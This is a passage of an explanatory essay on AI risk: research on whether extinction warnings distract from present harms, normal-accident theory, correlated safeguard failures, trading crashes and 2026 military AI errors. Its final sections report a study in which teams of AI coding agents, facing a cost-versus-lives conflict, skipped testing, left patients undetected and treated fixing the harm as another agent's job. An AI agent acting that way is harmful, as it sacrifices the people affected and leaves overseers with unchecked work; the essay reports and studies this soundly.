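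Turner's ranking counts against the idea that people fear extinction because they are indifferent to those AI is hurting now, or because their employers profit from the fear, though one man's ranking is not evidence that extinction is likely. His account is less flattering to some of the most famous people who share his fear. He writes that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a call for limits on AI that named autonomous weapons, then stayed publicly silent when the US government demanded such weapons. Russell, in whose laboratory Turner had worked for years, agreed on stage to push his organization for a statement supporting companies against government coercion, but no statement appeared. Turner concluded that society cannot rely on ethical people to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. Gebru, who does not trust companies to police themselves,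 would agree on this point.

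## Does concern about extinction reduce concern about present harm?

Alex Turner quit his job over a present harm even though he considered extinction a greater concern, so one person can care about both. The distraction argument, however, is about the public, governments and funders as a whole. For years, people on both sides made confident claims about it without checking them.

### The argument in steps

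Swoboda and colleagues put together a formal version of the argument from a Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by Timnit Gebru and others. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
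4. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in the future.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Each of the four effects combines a claim that something is happening with a claim about its cause. The first is fairly easy to check. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. The cause is harder to establish, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and could explain both the investment and the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions in their fields, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed the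 one on catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of the fourth effect.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some distraction. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which warns of extinction.) Their objections to the first premise are good, but the second matters more, because present harm might get as much attention as before, or more, even if executives dominate the discussion. Researchers can test this on individuals with an experiment, but for a ministry or a foundation they would have to follow its agenda and budget over several years.

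### What alarming headlines do to opinions

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group saw only warnings of catastrophe, another only immediate harms, and the third only benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

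Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this "capability" question might mix up probability and severity, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study asked all three questions.

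The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading nothing. "Clear" means the result was statistically significant by the usual test after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (clear) | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (clear); +0.31 on a 10-point scale (not clear) |
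| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (clear) | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale; +0.14 on a 10-point scale (neither clear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (not clear) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (not clear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (borderline) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (not clear) |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and in the first study they made people more worried about immediate harm too. The only result that favours the distraction argument came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harm would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. That result only just missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051, with a threshold of 0.05).

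The third study was larger and did not reproduce that drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is possible but one of 0.42 is unlikely. But all its participants were American, while half the participants in the second study were British. Nobody has checked whether the drop would recur in Britain.

In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because an existential catastrophe could end humanity. They may have used the scale loosely or not taken the question literally.

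The experiments also measured only the effect of reading five headlines once, and months of frightening news might have a different effect. The data support Hoes's summary in a University of Zurich press release better than they support the article's bolder title. Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, praised the study and said publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the effect on groups that lobby governments. He did not think the worry about those groups had come true either, because people concerned about present harm and those concerned about catastrophe had often benefited from each other's efforts,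 although they were generally unwilling to work together.

### The finite pool of worry

Richards and colleagues suggested that concern about extinction might distract from present harm because people and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed an earlier version of this idea to explain changes in environmental concern. Her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so a new threat reduces worry about old ones. The 2008 recession seemed to support it, because concern about climate change fell in both Britain and the United States.

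The Covid pandemic was a much stronger test, since few threats have disrupted public life so quickly. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, fell by 0.1 on a 5-point scale. When asked during lockdown which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

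Attention to climate change, however, did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less material about climate change as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing picked up briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

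In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. In an earlier poster on the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), they reported that people whose worry about Covid rose tended to become more worried about climate change as well, which they summed up as "worry begets worry".

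Other studies have found different results, and Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) describe the findings as mixed in their review, *Beyond the finite pool of worry*. Climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. In one large experiment, mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. A loss of policy support is closer than a change in worry to what critics of extinction talk fear.

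The distraction argument is mostly about attention, so the pandemic gives it some support. But Covid and climate change are separate subjects, while extinction and biased software are both about AI. In the 2020 poster, attention to Covid went along with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic affected directly. If warnings of extinction make people more interested in AI, biased software might likewise get more attention. It might get less if an editor wants one AI story a day and always picks the one about extinction.

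### Laws, searches and money

In late 2023, after the first wave of extinction warnings, Grunewald looked for signs that the warnings had reduced concern about present harm. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this evidence. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most capable models. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of existential harm diverts resources and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

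Google searches for present harms mostly rose after the spring warnings. Grunewald compared the months after the warnings with those between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, and measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much interest in each subject normally varies. Searches about algorithmic bias rose by 0.5, AI ethics by 1.0 and copyright by 1.3, while searches about lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. After allowing for general interest in AI, Grunewald estimated that interest in extinction had slightly reduced interest in copyright and slightly increased interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. On Twitter, Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan all gained followers faster around the time of the warnings.

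Funding rose too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. It also renewed its support for Gebru's institute, increasing it from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but didn't specify a period.

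None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in every aspect of AI rose sharply in 2023, and work on present harm might have grown even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the money may reflect earlier priorities. Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak but thought the pieces together gave some reason to doubt the argument.

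Later evidence on laws and searches gives the argument little support. When Trump revoked Biden's order, its measures on bias and on dangerous models ended together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through three years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports about people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

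Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and want the public to demand action on it, so these results were unwelcome to them. They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and warnings about extinction had the least, in every demographic group. They advise campaigners to talk about everyday harm instead. Because warnings about extinction moved so few people in 2025, they probably did not take much public energy away from other causes.

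### Agendas with limited room

The distraction argument is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. A person can worry about two things at once, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a minister has time to read only some briefings. A newspaper can hire more technology reporters as AI becomes a bigger story, but a reporter who spends this week covering extinction won't spend it covering benefits software.

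Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that governments gave priority to speculative catastrophes at the Bletchley summit and in the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries discussed rules for AI, and left a "visibility gap" around real harm. The researchers reviewed 167 papers to fill this gap and sorted what they found into 14 categories of harm to individuals, society or the natural world. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination.

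The review is good evidence that governments had plenty of research on present harm to draw on. It does not show how much of it they ignored, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues coded research papers and not agendas, minutes or budgets. It also does not show that governments ignored research because they feared extinction. The people AI harms most had little influence on policy before anyone in government worried about extinction, as Domínguez Hernández and colleagues suggest when they trace the problem to long-standing inequalities of power.

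Critics who say that concern about extinction reduces concern about present harm have better evidence in the agenda of the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organizers said they did not mean to minimize bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it with climate summits, which deal with global warming and leave air pollution to others.

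Dividing the work this way is reasonable if somebody else does the other part. Most countries have environment ministries and laws on air pollution, but laws on biased software were much newer in 2023. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say the Hiroshima process had the same priorities as Bletchley. If so, another forum that could have discussed present harm was also focused on other risks.

Settling the question would require tracking how ministries, foundations, newsrooms and conferences divided their time and money before and after the warnings, ideally in countries where the warnings got different amounts of coverage. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, still described the distraction argument as contested. It cited Domínguez Hernández and colleagues on one side and Hoes and Gilardi on the other, and left open the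 effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

### Polls in the autumn of 2026

The warnings of September 2026 were far more prominent than five headlines in a survey. Two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had once imagined people losing control slowly. If such warnings crowd out concern about ordinary harm, polls from the following weeks should show it.

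Concern about ordinary harm was already high. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 52% of Americans said in June 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll that Semafor reported that summer, nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

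*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) offers the most useful comparison because it repeated a question asked in March. On 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When people had to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Most people who feared for humanity's survival evidently still worried about misuse.

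Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported what share of Americans saw a "high risk" of various outcomes:

| Outcome | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | majority | majority |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% |
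| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |

After six weeks of warnings, extinction still came last. Democrats worried more about both extinction and inequality, whereas if the two concerns competed, we might expect the group that worried more about extinction to worry less about inequality. This could be because Democrats distrusted AI more in general, or because Trump had told his supporters that the danger was a hoax, so it does not prove that one concern causes the other.

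About two-thirds of respondents opposed building new data centres, and even more opposed having one in their own community. The warnings did not end this opposition, but without an earlier poll with the same question, we cannot tell whether they weakened it, as Lennard feared.

People also seem to have wanted more caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held that opinion in October, and 86% of Quinnipiac respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. The polls measure public opinion, though, and officials may have spent the same weeks working almost entirely on the danger of a takeover.

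### A dispute between groups

Some people who fear extinction think the distraction argument comes from a competition between two groups for respect. If governments act against extinction, they imply that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right and Gebru was wrong, and the public may then take Yudkowsky more seriously on everything else and Gebru less seriously on biased software. Newspapers also have limited space for police incompetence and police corruption, but nobody says that reports of incompetence distract from corruption. The same people usually complain about both, so a reporter who interviews them about one gives them a chance to bring up the other.

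This explains why the dispute is so bitter even though there is little evidence of a direct trade-off. It also makes one version of the argument more reasonable than its opponents admit. Advisory panels have limited seats, and a minister who fills them with experts on superintelligence will probably hear less about wrongful arrests. But as warnings about extinction spread in 2023, Whittaker and Bender gained followers and Gebru's institute kept its funding, so the critics did not lose public attention or their donors' support.

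A group's motive does not show that its argument is wrong. Gebru and other critics also have a simpler objection, that the danger is imaginary. A campaigner against police corruption would be annoyed if every interviewer asked about officers possessed by demons, and would rightly call the subject a distraction even if it attracted more viewers. People who think extinction is a real possibility will not accept the comparison. Grunewald therefore eventually decided that the dispute about distraction was not very important, and that both sides would do better to discuss how likely and how bad the dangers are. Drawing some attention away from other problems may be justified if extinction is a serious possibility. If it is not, the attention is wasted even when no other problem is neglected as a result.

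### The reverse effect

Talk of mundane harm could also make people less worried about catastrophe. Some people who fear extinction believe this has already happened in Washington. They say many officials came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against biased software, which conservatives disliked, and then stopped listening to anyone who used it. Vance complained about both safety and ideological bias in his Paris speech, which is consistent with their account, but one speech cannot show what caused his attitude.

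There is much less research on the reverse question, whether concern about present harm reduces concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate harm and asked it about existential risk. Their article plots that group's ratings but gives effect sizes only for the headlines about catastrophe. They have published their data, so another researcher could calculate the missing effect sizes without running a new experiment.

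## How small failures spread, and when they stop

Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk depends on small failures growing into large ones, but most stay small, as when a mistyped address delays one parcel or a misread scan harms one patient. Sociologists and engineers have spent decades studying the exceptions, at first in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. Those accidents began with a stuck valve or a missed step, not with a machine that had goals.

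### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979:

1. The main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept giving off heat.
2. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance two days earlier, so no water got through.
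3. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open and let cooling water escape.
4. A light in the control room went out, which operators took to mean that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.
5. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

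None of these faults was remarkable alone, and the plant's designers had planned for most of them separately. Perrow thought two properties of the plant made them so dangerous together. It had complex interactions, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways operators could not see or anticipate. It was also tightly coupled, meaning that each step followed quickly from the last, with little spare time or material and few substitutes if something failed.

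A system can be tightly coupled without having complex interactions, and the reverse is also possible. A dam is tightly coupled, but the effects of a crack are easy to understand. A university has many complex interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so people have time to fix a problem in one department before it spreads. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with both properties. He called them "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

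He also thought such systems were hard to manage well. Complex interactions require people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that may interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, pieces of metal that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

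Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the theory to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI often has both properties. People cannot easily see how it reaches its output, developers connect it to other software, and competition pushes companies to run it faster than anyone can supervise. An error can therefore spread before anyone detects it. Maas considered some large, cascading AI failures inevitable but thought regulators could make them rarer by examining how organizations connect and use a system as well as the system itself.

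By this reasoning, the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. If a language model drafts letters that a clerk reads before posting, the clerk can catch a mistake before it goes out. If it approves payments that trigger other payments within a second, a mistake may reach a dozen banks before anyone can check it. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes in both places, but each mistake would still spread as far.

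Other researchers thought Perrow was too gloomy. From the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. All were complex and tightly coupled, yet they had very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. They also found that these organizations rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one often-repeated story, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Officers diverted the aircraft in the air until the crew found the tool, and they commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

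The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. In one of them, on 25 October 1962 during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so it gave pilots there the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

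Sagan sided more with Perrow, though his evidence does not refute the Berkeley researchers, because people did stop the aircraft. Both theories are hard to test, because Perrow's supporters can attribute a clean record to luck and the Berkeley group's supporters can attribute an accident to a lapse in discipline. The Berkeley findings also apply poorly to AI companies. Carrier crews practise for months with equipment that changes slowly, and the navy pays for far more people than it would need if nothing ever went wrong. An AI company may replace its main product several times a year, and delay can put it behind its competitors.

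### When safeguards share a weakness

Engineers usually protect a dangerous system with several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. This works very well if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose there are three, and each fails 1% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

All three then fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a power cut. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and the remaining failures are still independent:

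0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001

The chance that everything fails is now about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher, although each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how sensitive the result is to a small overlap:

| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from the common cause | Chance that all three fail |
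|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the power cut would disable it too. Giving one of the existing three its own generator would help much more.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models. For example, a bank might use a language model to screen payments for fraud, its auditor might use the same model to check the bank's work, and the regulator might use it to summarize the audit. If a forged invoice gets past the model at the bank, it may get past the other two checks for the same reason.

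Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions and job applications, not power grids, so it does not measure how often three real safeguards would fail together. It is still good evidence that a second model is not a fully independent check.

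In the largest real example so far, a faulty update to ordinary security software from the company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations that morning, although they had nothing in common except a supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Organizations that used other security software kept working, and computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes did not receive the faulty update.

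### Two failures on the stock market

Financial markets offer the best records of automated systems failing quickly, because exchanges log every trade to a fraction of a second.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the Flash Crash. The two federal regulators that investigated it described this sequence:

- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price.
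- 2:41 to 2:44: High-speed trading firms, which had bought many of the contracts, started selling them too. The price fell about 3%.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: These firms traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program could not tell this from real demand. The price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.
- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
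- 2:40 to 3:00: Meanwhile, many firms' systems had stopped trading in individual shares because prices were moving so strangely. With few buyers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. By 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices, and that evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

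People still disagree about the cause. The Chicago exchange said the fund's sale was too small a part of the market to explain the crash, and in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, including on the day of the crash. But the crash didn't require any firm's software to be broken. Each program did roughly what its owners wanted, and the damage came from how the programs reacted to one another, which is close to what Perrow meant by complex interactions.

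Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had a simpler failure on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician installing new software had missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on that function, which no longer stopped when it should because programmers had moved the code that stopped it years earlier.

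- From about 8 a.m.: Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the system. Nobody acted on them, because the company had not designed them as alerts.
- 9:30: The market opened. The eighth server began sending orders for shares and went on sending them after customers' orders were complete.
- During the next 45 minutes: Staff looked for the fault while the market was open. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers on which it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too.
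- About 10:15: Knight finally stopped the orders. It had started with 212 small customer orders and made more than 4 million trades.

Knight's mistake cost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks, so Knight had to bear most of the loss. Outside investors put in $400 million within days to keep the company in business, and a rival took it over the following year.

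The two failures stopped for different reasons. In 2010 the exchange had set in advance the kind of price movement that would halt trading, so its system could act without anyone having to understand the problem first. Knight had no spending limit that would cut off its server, so the losses continued until people worked out what was wrong. The rest of the market was mostly unharmed because the fault lay within one company and other firms were willing to trade against it.

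### Two military cases in 2026

The false report about a merchant ship that The Paper raised with Gebru circulated through the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. It said the ship, which was Chinese, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN that September, says the report "immediately set off alarm bells". The military was preparing to board the ship, although some later accounts wrongly describe a planned attack.

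ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the steps that CNN reported. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

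The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Readers are somewhat wary of a chatbot's answer, but a report in the usual format looks as though trained people have already checked it. The error therefore became more credible as it spread, though nobody had added any evidence.

CNN's account depends on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". That is possible, but China might have responded to a boarding with a diplomatic protest. It is also unclear whether officials took a second look because a rule required it, which would mean the safeguard worked, or because one officer happened to be suspicious, which would mean the military was lucky.

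Nobody caught the error behind the bombing of a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. Grossman blamed the bombing on over-reliance on AI. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and at least 123 of them were reportedly children.

The fault began years earlier as an out-of-date American intelligence record that listed the site as military. By 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and in 2019 American analysts noticed the change, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. They recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command, which ran the war,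 later created coordinates from the old information (Military Times repeats their account).

AI's role is disputed. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unpublished Pentagon review blamed reliance on Maven, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Some officers had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, those officers were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

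David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace suggests there was little time to search a second database for every address, although a target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention because many people worked on targets at the same time and may have prepared some long before.

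The military can also make this mistake without AI. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because planners had misidentified the building and the databases they used to check for embassies still showed the old address. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reports that he described targeting as a neglected career and said he could already hardly find people for it in 2017. The shortage of trained staff therefore began before the military came to depend on Maven, and it gave commanders a reason to rely on the system.

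The strongest argument against Maven, the U.S. military's AI software, may be about scale, because in a war a faster system can act on more existing mistakes before anyone corrects them. There is little evidence on this. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a good reply to people who promote Maven as humane, but it does not show that Maven made targeting less accurate.

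Both cases quickly became part of the argument about AI's real dangers. CNN presented the ship as a more immediate danger than AI going out of control, which is a reasonable claim about timing. In *The Real Danger Of AI*, Johnstone (2026) used the ship and the school to argue that the biggest threat is the people in charge of AI, and she described the leaked Pentagon review as an official conclusion. She does not dismiss the risk of extinction, but thinks that if AI gets everyone killed, it will be because powerful people built it into weapons.

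### Why teams of AI agents check less

In both military cases, people seem to have assumed that somebody or something else had checked. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

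AI agents can behave in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to teams of agents running the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and repeated most software tests about 30 times. In these tests, each team had a manager that divided up the work and eight coders that each wrote one part.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people:

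(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between money and lives. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams missed roughly 16 or 17 more patients out of 28 than single agents did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had another AI model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Agents in teams that discovered this were also less likely to fix it and sometimes treated it as another agent's job. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference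 shrank to about 4 points. This is a statistical association, but it fits the explanation well.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and a group chat helped only some models. The best results came when the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required and also made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. Similarly, on the carriers the Berkeley group studied, people who see a danger also have the authority to stop the work.

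The results varied more on other jobs. When agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams did worse by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for one older model and smaller for most of the rest. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from how the team did on a different job.

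All the models came from one company, and every agent in a team ran the same model, so nobody knows whether a mixed team would check more. The researchers also chose jobs in which safety and business goals had to conflict. Even so, the finding matters for anyone hoping to make AI safer by adding agents to watch one another. Developers have good reasons to train agents to stay within their assignments, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but if every agent in a team does so, there may be none checking the work as a whole.

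### What stopped the failures

| Case | How long the fault lasted | What stopped it | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the pause | An automatic five-second halt | Most prices recovered within the hour |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes of trading | Staff stopped the orders | Over $460 million, and the company's independence |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | From the analyst's report until shortly before the boarding | Officials re-examined the report | None known |
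| Minab, 2026 | At least seven years in the records | Nothing | More than 150 deaths |

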